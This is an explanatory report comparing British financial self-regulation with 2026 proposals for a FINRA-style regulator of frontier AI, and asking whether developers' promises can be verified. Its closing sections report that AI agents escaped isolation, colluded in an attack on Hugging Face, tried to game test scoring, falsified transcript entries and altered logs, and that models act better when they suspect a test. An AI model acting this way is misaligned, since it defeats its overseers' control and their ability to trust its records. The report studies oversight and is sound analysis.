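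Firms had to put customers back, as nearly as possible, in the position they would have been in without the bad advice. Three years after the review began, firms had compensated only 7,000 of the estimated 600,000 people they had misled, according to government figures in Hansard (1997), the official record of parliamentary debates. By October 2002, they had reviewed 1,570,079 cases, found a loss in 1,099,907 of them and compensated 1,006,173 people (Hansard (2002)). The FSA's chairman put the total compensation at about £11.5 billion (Professional Adviser's *Pension holders repaid £11.5bn*), or roughly £10,500 per loss. The FSA expected administration to cost another £2 billion, according to Compliance Monitor's *Pensions review update*.

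Andrew Large, who chaired SIB from 1992 to 1997, wrote in his final report as chairman that the two-tier system had created "hostility" between regulators, and that pensions mis-selling was the most striking example of the resulting delays (quoted in Prospect's *Can finance be regulated?*). But firms were slow under the new system too. In August 2002, the Financial Services Authority (2002) found that the insurer Royal & Sun Alliance would finish the first phase of its review four years late. Ministers also helped speed up progress after 1997 by summoning the pension companies within weeks of taking office and demanding proposals for immediate action.

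### Maxwell's pension funds and IMRO

After Robert Maxwell, the owner of the *Daily Mirror*, died in November 1991, about £450 million was found to be missing from his companies' pension funds. Maxwell had treated the funds and the companies as one business, according to the pensions magazine IPE. From 1985, the Mirror's pension fund lent money to his private businesses, and the funds bought large holdings in his listed company. One of his companies held some of the funds' assets, so, as with Madoff, a regulator that relied on the firm's own records could not be sure the assets were there.

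IMRO regulated two Maxwell companies that managed pension money. In a parliamentary debate in June 1992, the opposition's spokesman, Michael Meacher, said that IMRO had not visited one of them for nearly two years after authorizing it (Hansard (1992)). He said IMRO then declared the other satisfactory despite finding "no formal record" of transactions, even though it considered such a record an essential control. Meacher was arguing against the government, but the chancellor of the exchequer, Norman Lamont, reported that July that SIB had also found serious deficiencies in IMRO's supervision of both companies (Hansard (1992)).

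*Lamont takes regulators to task* (Nisse and Durman, 1992) reports that SIB considered revoking IMRO's authority, which it had never considered doing to an SRO before. IMRO's chairman resigned, and SIB pressed IMRO's chief executive to leave early. Abolishing IMRO would have been harder than removing its leaders, because somebody still had to regulate the country's fund managers.

IMRO was not solely to blame for the failure. The Department of Trade and Industry had licensed two Maxwell companies before the SROs took over, and one of Maxwell's associates wrote that the department's approval would strengthen an application to IMRO. IMRO was responsible for fund managers but not for checking whether the pension funds' trustees did their duty. Lamont also said the affair raised questions about SIB's oversight of IMRO.

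Warner (1992), in *City*, conceded that the government might have done no better but objected that self-regulation left nobody liable for the loss. In the Barlow Clowes fraud, where a government department had licensed the firm, the government initially paid investors about £160 million. But it offered the Maxwell pensioners £2.5 million in emergency funding and asked the financial industry for donations. Abolishing SROs did not give investors a right to damages from the regulator, because the statute that set up the FSA protected it from most such claims.

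### Large's 1993 review

After the Maxwell thefts, Lamont asked Large to review how SIB did its job. Large had been the first chairman of The Securities Association, so he knew the system at both levels. According to Lamont's summary in Hansard (1993), Large's May 1993 report considered a single statutory regulator but concluded that the case for such an extreme step had not been made. Another overhaul would certainly have caused disruption, with uncertain benefits.

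Large recommended that SIB lead the system more actively by setting standards for the SROs, checking how the SROs met them and making sure they enforced the rules. SIB would also set up a unit to study the costs of compliance and publish progress reports every six months. IMRO had begun to correct weaknesses in six areas. It hired more monitoring staff, concentrated on riskier firms, tightened admissions and improved its handling of emergencies. It also introduced new rules for pension schemes and revised its code on board members' interests.

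Large thought SIB could do all this with its existing powers. The Independent was less confident, because SIB could publicly criticize only the firms it regulated directly, and it was encouraging those firms to move to other regulators. The newspaper also wished Large had examined the deeper questions more thoroughly. Large's later complaint about "hostility" suggests that closer supervision did not fix the relationship between SIB and the SROs.

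### Barings

In February 1995, the merchant bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, lost £827 million in unauthorized trading. Leeson was betting on the direction of Japanese markets and hiding the losses in secret accounts, while his managers thought he was exploiting small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges at little risk. He could conceal this because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up one of these roles, but the bank did not act on their advice.

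The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry blamed Barings' management above all. The group's main supervisor was the Bank of England, not an SRO. In 1993, the Bank had informally excused Barings from giving notice before risking more than 25 percent of its capital in one place, and it took almost two years to restore the limit. The SFA, which regulated Barings' securities business in London, also missed the losses, but Barings had sent it inaccurate reports. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) lists the SFA among several supervisors on two continents that failed to detect the problem.

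The Barings inquiry saw no need for fundamental changes to the regulatory framework (Hansard (1995)). Kenneth Clarke, then chancellor, ridiculed the idea of moving "a lot of brass plates about" while the same people did the regulating. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, blamed a "flawed structure" and an old boys' network. The Barings case supports Brown's complaint about informal supervision, but it is poor evidence against SROs because it was the central bank that supervised Barings informally.

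The SFA's later discipline of Barings' executives damaged its reputation more. According to The Independent's *Barings men fined and barred*, the SFA suspended the registration of the former head of the banking group for two years and ordered him to pay £10,000 in costs, but cleared the bank's chairman and deputy chairman of responsibility. The article quotes a representative of investors who had lost money as saying that this "beggars belief". Leniency toward senior figures would fit the theory of capture, but personal misconduct is also harder to prove against people further from the trading.

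### Brown's decision and the arguments over it

Brown became chancellor in May 1997 and announced the end of self-regulation on May 20. SIB would take over the SROs' work and the Bank of England's supervision of banks. Brown argued that the two-tier system confused investors and blurred responsibility, and that a fully statutory regulator would put the public interest first. His other main argument was that banks, securities firms and insurers were merging into groups that did all three kinds of business. One bank could have five regulators, each of which oversaw only part of it.

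Clarke, by then in opposition, objected that banking, insurance and investment had required separate regulators with separate skills. He also criticized Brown for throwing the system into turmoil before publishing detailed plans. Large had earlier warned that a reorganized system was not guaranteed to work better, according to The Independent.

Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, agreed that the SROs could not cope with firms that spanned several businesses, but he wanted two regulators, one to oversee the soundness of financial institutions and the other to protect consumers. His plan became known as "Twin Peaks". When SIB produced its plan for a single regulator two months after Brown's announcement, Taylor complained that it had taken the standard SRO and "fed it on steroids", according to Accountancy Age's *Judgement day* (1997). Free-market critics objected to statutory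 regulation altogether. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Does Britain need a financial regulator?* argues that bodies such as the FSA lack clear accountability and the incentive to develop good rules.

### How the FSA took over

The change took more than four years:

1. In October 1997, SIB changed its name to the Financial Services Authority.
2. In June 1998, the FSA took over banking supervision from the Bank of England. The SROs' staff also moved to the FSA, which did the SROs' work under contract while the SROs kept their legal powers.
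3. In June 2000, Parliament passed the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, after a joint committee of both houses had examined a draft.
4. On December 1, 2001, the Act came into force, the FSA received its full powers and the SROs' role ended.

Much of the old system survived. The FSA was still a company limited by guarantee, as SIB had been, and firms still funded it through levies. Brown had wanted to keep "practitioner involvement", so the 2000 Act required a panel of industry representatives and another of consumers. The FSA had to consider the panels' advice and explain any disagreement in writing, but the panels could not overrule it. The largest change was that the Treasury now appointed the board, and no SRO's governing body stood between the regulator and the firms.

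### The FSA's own failures

In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The FSA's internal auditors later found that it had assigned too few people to the bank and that they had not pressed its managers hard enough about the weaknesses in its business. The FSA reached similar conclusions about its supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government had rescued with £45.5 billion. An industry that has lost its seats on a regulator's board can still lobby the ministers who appoint the board, and the FSA's 2011 report on RBS also described political pressure for "light touch" regulation.

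The FSA did not end mis-selling either. Banks had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers did not need it or could never have claimed on it. Financial firms paid at least £22.2 billion in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). This was nearly twice the bill for personal pensions, before adjusting for inflation. However, banks had sold many of the policies before the FSA began regulating insurance sales in 2005.

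In April 2013, Parliament replaced the FSA with two regulators, an arrangement close to Taylor's plan. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how all kinds of financial firms treat customers. The FCA is legally the same company that began as SIB, now under its third name. Former members of the British Steel pension scheme, who had transferred out of their final salary pensions, have since made the familiar complaint that the FCA was slow to protect them from bad advice, according to a report by the Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the regulator.

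### Funding, governance and fragmentation

The industry funded SIB, the SROs, the FSA and the two regulators that followed it. Britain's experience therefore shows that a country can end self-regulation without asking taxpayers to pay for the replacement. It cannot show whether industry funding weakens enforcement, because the source of funding never changed.

Expensive failures continued after industry governance changed, so practitioners on the governing bodies cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier scandals. But the comparison does not show that industry governance was harmless. The FSA had a much wider job than the SROs, which had never been responsible for the solvency of the country's banks, so Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland are weak evidence of how the SROs would have performed. Mis-selling is a closer comparison, but the products and the number of customers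 were different.

The evidence against fragmentation is stronger. Fragmentation left Fimbra short of money, gave some banks five regulators and, in Large's view, delayed compensation for pension customers. This argument applies less to FINRA, which was formed by a merger, though the United States still regulates brokers and investment advisers separately. A single regulator can also overlook risks, and part of the case for breaking up the FSA was that it had concentrated on how firms treated customers and neglected whether banks were sound. Britain now divides regulation by purpose instead of by type of business, so the same regulator oversees the sale of a pension whether an insurer or an independent adviser sells it.

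## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

Britain gave up on self-regulation in finance, but in 2026 Google and some Trump administration officials proposed extending the American version to artificial intelligence. The proposed body would cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of them already publish safety frameworks, in which they list the dangers they test their models for, set thresholds, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon until it has added safeguards. Each developer writes its own framework, runs the tests and judges whether it has kept its promises.

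### Why developers wanted a regulator

Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first of these designs in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that competition makes voluntary promises unreliable. A developer that delays a model's release by a month for extra testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that did not wait. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had cut its testing time. If every developer had to run the same tests, none would lose business by running them.

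In June, the government gave developers another reason to support an SRO. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, which led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway has good reason to prefer a body with published rules and a vote for its members, so developers' support for an SRO is weak evidence that it would be strict.

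### Thomas's April and July designs

In the April version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. The Forum was a voluntary association that included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI.

If a member's model scored above a set level on the Forum's test of biological risk, the member would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, it could not release the model until it fixed the problem. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. For the fines to work, Congress would have to let the Forum collect them in court, a right the Exchange Act does not give FINRA.

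*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) revised the plan in July. Membership would initially cover any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do, so the agency would eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas gives that job to the agency because existing members would be tempted to set the test to suit themselves.

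Thomas's April proposal gave each member its own board seat. Under his July proposal, members would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups of sitting governors, and the agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom developers respect, but this rule would also let developers block anyone they expect to be strict. The independent majority would be safest if it were written into the statute, because an SRO can ask to change its by-laws, as FINRA is now doing to give the industry a majority.

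Thomas replaced members' fees with a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 percent, each $100 billion of spending on computing would raise $200 million. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so this would pay for about 200 engineers and leave nothing for the computing power their tests would need. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer than fees from perhaps a dozen members would. But Google would remain an important source of money because it both develops frontier models and sells computing power on a large scale.

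Thomas expects an SRO to write only the minimum set of rules unless it is pressured to do more. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot penalize an inadequate proposal. The SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. Thomas would give the AI agency both powers, so that it could set a deadline for a proposal and impose its own rule if the SRO's was inadequate. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, a credible threat of this kind makes an SRO do more than its members would like.

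The SRO's examiners would audit a developer's whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety tests. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the agency would handle suspensions and large fines. The employee who signed off on a company's tests might need a license from the SRO and, like a broker, would risk losing it.

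Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The agency would test these models at public expense and keep a register of approved ones. A business that deployed one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would get around these limits, but expects the limits to cover most business use.

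### Google's and Hassabis's versions

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would begin with much less than Thomas wants. Until common standards exist, each developer would write its own framework and hire an established audit firm to check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. In this first stage, a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. Later, auditors would test the models themselves against the FARO's technical standards.

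Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, and a company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report became final. Only the FARO would receive the report. Confidentiality makes sense for details a hacker could use, but the public would learn less than it does from FINRA, which publishes its settlements.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put more weight on testing the models. He proposed in July that developers volunteer their models to a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and could also look for signs of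 deception. Developers would help design the first tests. Eventually, the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis compares it to FINRA but does not name a supervising agency or describe fines, disciplinary hearings or appeals, which are much of what makes FINRA an enforcer. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal.

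### The Bessent plan and how the designs compare

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It would let AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worried about AI-assisted hacking, set safety standards together. Many other details were undecided or unreported.

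| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same at first, then a test of capability | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry governors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
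| Supervising agency | A new agency inside the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Federal, but unnamed | SEC |
| Who sets standards | The SRO, with the agency's approval | Developers at first, then the FARO | The standards body | AI and financial firms jointly |
| Testing before release | Compulsory | Developers attest to their own tests at first | Voluntary, then compulsory | Unclear |
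| Sanctions | Extra testing by the SRO; suspensions and large fines by the agency | Not specified | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not reported |
| Foreign models | Certification before US cloud companies can offer them | Covered if released in the US, with mutual recognition between countries | Covered | Not reported |
| Open-weight models | A public register of approved models | Not specified | Covered | Not reported |

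All three published designs rely on industry money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what counts as safe, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the standards better than Thomas's levy, but somebody would have to find the outside money every year.

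The same article raises a problem that FINRA has never had. An AI examiner may discover something that is itself a national security secret, such as a model's ability to break into a particular kind of system. A body with early access to every leading American model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Google's proposal would allow the FARO's staff to hold security clearances, which would help them work with the government but would not make the body less of a target.

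### Rival designs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency able to block AI model releases. A government agency would avoid most of the constitutional doubts about private enforcement. Thomas concedes that Congress could let such an agency take industry funding and pay market salaries, but says that in practice Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. Britain's financial regulators are statutory bodies funded by industry levies, so the disagreement is mainly about what Congress would accept.

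OpenAI's plan builds on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. Thomas's plan also uses CAISI, as the core of its supervising agency.

The policy analyst Dean Ball prefers a voluntary scheme in which the government would certify private governing bodies, and a developer that joined one would gain protection from some lawsuits. In the version Thomas describes, a serious lapse by one member could cause the whole body to lose its certification, so careful developers would avoid lax bodies. Thomas objects that this works poorly when a body has few members, and that setting a minimum size would bring the scheme close to an SRO. A developer that valued speed more than legal protection could also stay out. California's SB 813, a bill under which licensed private organizations would verify developers' safety, is voluntary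 as well.

Another proposal, known as regulatory markets, would require a private auditor's approval before release. A government-organized group of experts would set the standards and license the auditors. Thomas objects that the experts would have to run their own tests to check the auditors' results, and so would repeat much of the auditors' work.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, the news outlet Transformer reported in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and another draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three has become law. Thomas thinks an SRO could pass because industry would get a single national standard and safety advocates would get enforceable rules. These bills offer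 industry much less in return for its support, because they would not override stronger state laws.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs, provided they do not replace public oversight. Thomas's July design partly meets this objection because the agency he proposes could write rules and punish developers itself.

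### The legal objections

An AI SRO would need an act of Congress to bind developers, because no federal law requires AI companies to join one. Thomas agrees that a full SRO needs legislation but thinks the president could start without it. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would be exempt from antitrust law. The group would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. A developer willing to give up government contracts could still ignore the guidelines.

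Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel under antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to exempt coordination on safety. That exemption would be fairly easy to apply to a common test for biological risk, but much harder to apply to Hassabis's coordinated slowdown, because a slowdown could protect the public and also spare the leading companies from competing with one another. The Nasdaq dealers' convention is a reason to keep any exemption narrow, since members of an SRO can also use their contacts with one another to protect their profits.

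The private nondelegation doctrine, which Alpine invoked against FINRA, requires the government to supervise a private regulator. Thomas therefore has the agency approve every new rule and lets it enforce the rules alongside the SRO. This makes his design easier to defend in court but may make it slower than he promised. In April, he proposed that updates to tests take effect immediately and that the agency be able to suspend them later, but in July he wrote that the doctrine prohibits an SRO's rules from taking effect without government approval. Some of FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, so a fast track might survive in court. But a new test would be hard to call minor, because it could decide whether a company may sell its main product.

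In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) makes the broader objection that FINRA already violates the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers and that an AI version would too. Judge Howell rejected Alpine's form of this argument because FINRA is private.

An AI SRO might find it harder to use that defense, because the government would be more closely involved in choosing its board. Under Thomas's plan, Congress might name the first independent governors and the agency could veto later ones, although a veto is weaker than the power to appoint. Thomas would also let only the board remove its members. If a court decided that the SRO was part of the government, this protection from removal by the president would be a separate constitutional problem. Neither of Thomas's articles, both published before Morgan's,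 deals with the appointments question.

Bessent would have the SEC supervise the body. Thomas considers the SEC's experience with SROs unmatched, but says it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would instead take CAISI's model-testing staff out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, and turn them into a separate agency within the Commerce Department. The department usually promotes industry's interests, but Thomas argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any agency's attitude will follow the party in power, so the SRO's board has to supply the independence. That would be hard for the board, because all its members need developers' votes.

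### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

The administration drafted an executive order calling for an AI SRO and circulated it internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By late August, progress had stopped. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, which Nvidia and other technology companies opposed.

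On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

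1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later, but for now it lacks most of what makes FINRA a regulator.

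| | FINRA | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most broker-dealers | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Rules | Binding, under SEC supervision | Each company's own controls, with common standards to follow |
| Inspection | FINRA's examiners, who can demand records | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who receives the findings | FINRA, which can bring charges | The company's own directors |
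| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None |
| Outside supervision | The SEC, which can overturn penalties and sanction FINRA | A White House task force with no new rules to enforce |

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well because he used to chair the SEC. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

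The task force is also building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but the accord gives them no power to impose penalties.

On December 3, the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. By December 31, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The commitments are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could start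 work a month before the company has any minimum standards to check.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that Clayton might let industry leaders establish an SRO for safety and security standards. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

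## Whether such a body could verify what AI developers do

Whether the auditors hired under the September accord, or a future SRO's examiners, could tell if a developer had kept its promises depends on how precisely the developer worded them and on who else has records of what it did.

### Checking two promises and a share count

In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anyone can check this by comparing publication dates. Another promise, about models that Anthropic uses internally, is harder to check. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, because the model could carry out sabotage or automate AI research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

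Suppose a developer with this rule starts using a new model on March 1, records its determination on March 20 and publishes its analysis on April 15. Going by the recorded date, it published four days before the deadline. If its staff had actually reached that determination on March 5, the analysis was 11 days late. If nobody had recorded a determination, the 30-day period would never have begun.

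An examiner could check the promise in four steps:

1. Note the publication date, which is public.
2. Find the memo or minutes that record the determination. The company writes these, so the examiner would also read test results and staff messages from the preceding weeks for signs of an earlier conclusion.
3. Look for models that the company never assessed, by comparing its list of assessed models with its records of computing use and staff access. The company makes these records too, but if different departments keep them for different purposes, hiding a model would mean altering all of them.
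4. Look for evidence outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills or the testimony of former employees.

The policy also contains vaguer promises. When Anthropic changes the safeguards it has described in a report, it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. An examiner could determine whether a safeguard had changed and whether Anthropic had reported the change. But two honest examiners could disagree about whether the attempt was strong or whether the added risk was significant.

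Vague rules can still be enforced. FINRA punishes breaches of "just and equitable principles of trade", and its hearing panels decide what the phrase means, subject to appeal by firms. At Anthropic, by contrast, the executive responsible for the policy also interprets it.

A broker's customer holdings are much easier to check than what an AI developer does. An examiner can compare the firm's statements with the records of a third party, the Depository Trust Company, which nobody did in Madoff's case.

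| | Customer holdings | The 30-day analysis | The "strong attempt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record to check | Number of shares | Two dates | Descriptions of safeguards before and after a change |
| Who makes it | The broker | The developer | The developer |
| Test of completeness | Add up all customers' statements | Compare assessed models with computing and access records | Look for changes the developer did not report |
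| Independent source | The depository, and customers' own copies | Cloud bills and employees, at best | Outside experts' opinions |
| What proves a breach | Too few shares | A late or missing analysis | Nothing clear-cut |

### Rules that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It publishes each version and describes the changes, some of which strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

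But a developer that writes its own rules can also relax them, unlike a broker, which cannot give itself more time after filing a report late. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed a trivial lapse: it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, for the plausible reason that it wanted to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic also publishes a list of dated safety goals. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff to work on more immediate improvements. After studying how it retains data, it started a project to improve those practices but decided not to set a date for it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company, but that the goals are not hard commitments.

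An examiner could also check whether Anthropic has met the goals it says it has met. One goal was to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that worked better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists this as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. To verify this, an examiner would need a list of the weaknesses each method found.

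The thresholds that trigger safeguards can change too. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test is now whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this a reasonable main concern but worried that it left out other routes to such weapons. He expects developers to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

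An SRO could solve this part of the problem, because a member cannot on its own amend the SRO's rules. But precise rules would not guarantee useful tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon score too high for a test to distinguish between them, and a certificate issued one day may not describe a system that keeps changing. An examiner could confirm that a developer ran the right test on time and still not know how dangerous the model was. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures.

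Models also often identify a situation as a possible test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. This makes behavioral tests less reliable and records of a model's behavior in real work more important.

### What outside evaluators have seen

American developers do not have to show their models to government evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary program and ruled out using the order as a basis for licensing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, provides the best evidence on outside access in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

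| METR's work | What it received | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Covered only the section on automated research |
| Pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about internal use and monitoring | Companies could withdraw silently and remove private information |
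| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI set the dates and could remove private information |

In the pilot, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments very resistant to the companies' security measures.

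METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the study as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may well be true, but METR acknowledged that it had not designed the study to provide "robust accountability". A company could drop out partway through without the public knowing. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies removed information. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It made these concessions partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies. FINRA's examiners do not need a broker's goodwill, because a broker that withdraws from an examination breaks FINRA's rules.

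The August investigation concerned OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

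Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had first planned for two days, but invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. It did not pay METR, though it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in a summary that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine those events, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95 percent of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI let them publish only 30 excerpts from the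 agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigation gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did over about a week. It could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, which an examiner would need to know before letting similar work continue.

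Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One argued that the investigation was not independent, because METR relied on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had expanded METR's access when asked. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of its edits, but stood by its conclusions.

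### Logs that the models can alter

Agents had falsified entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, making the transcript show one command while they ran another. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that included a pause, but the result came back immediately and contained the word "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments like this. Agents also changed some other logs. METR did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts, but could not rule it out.

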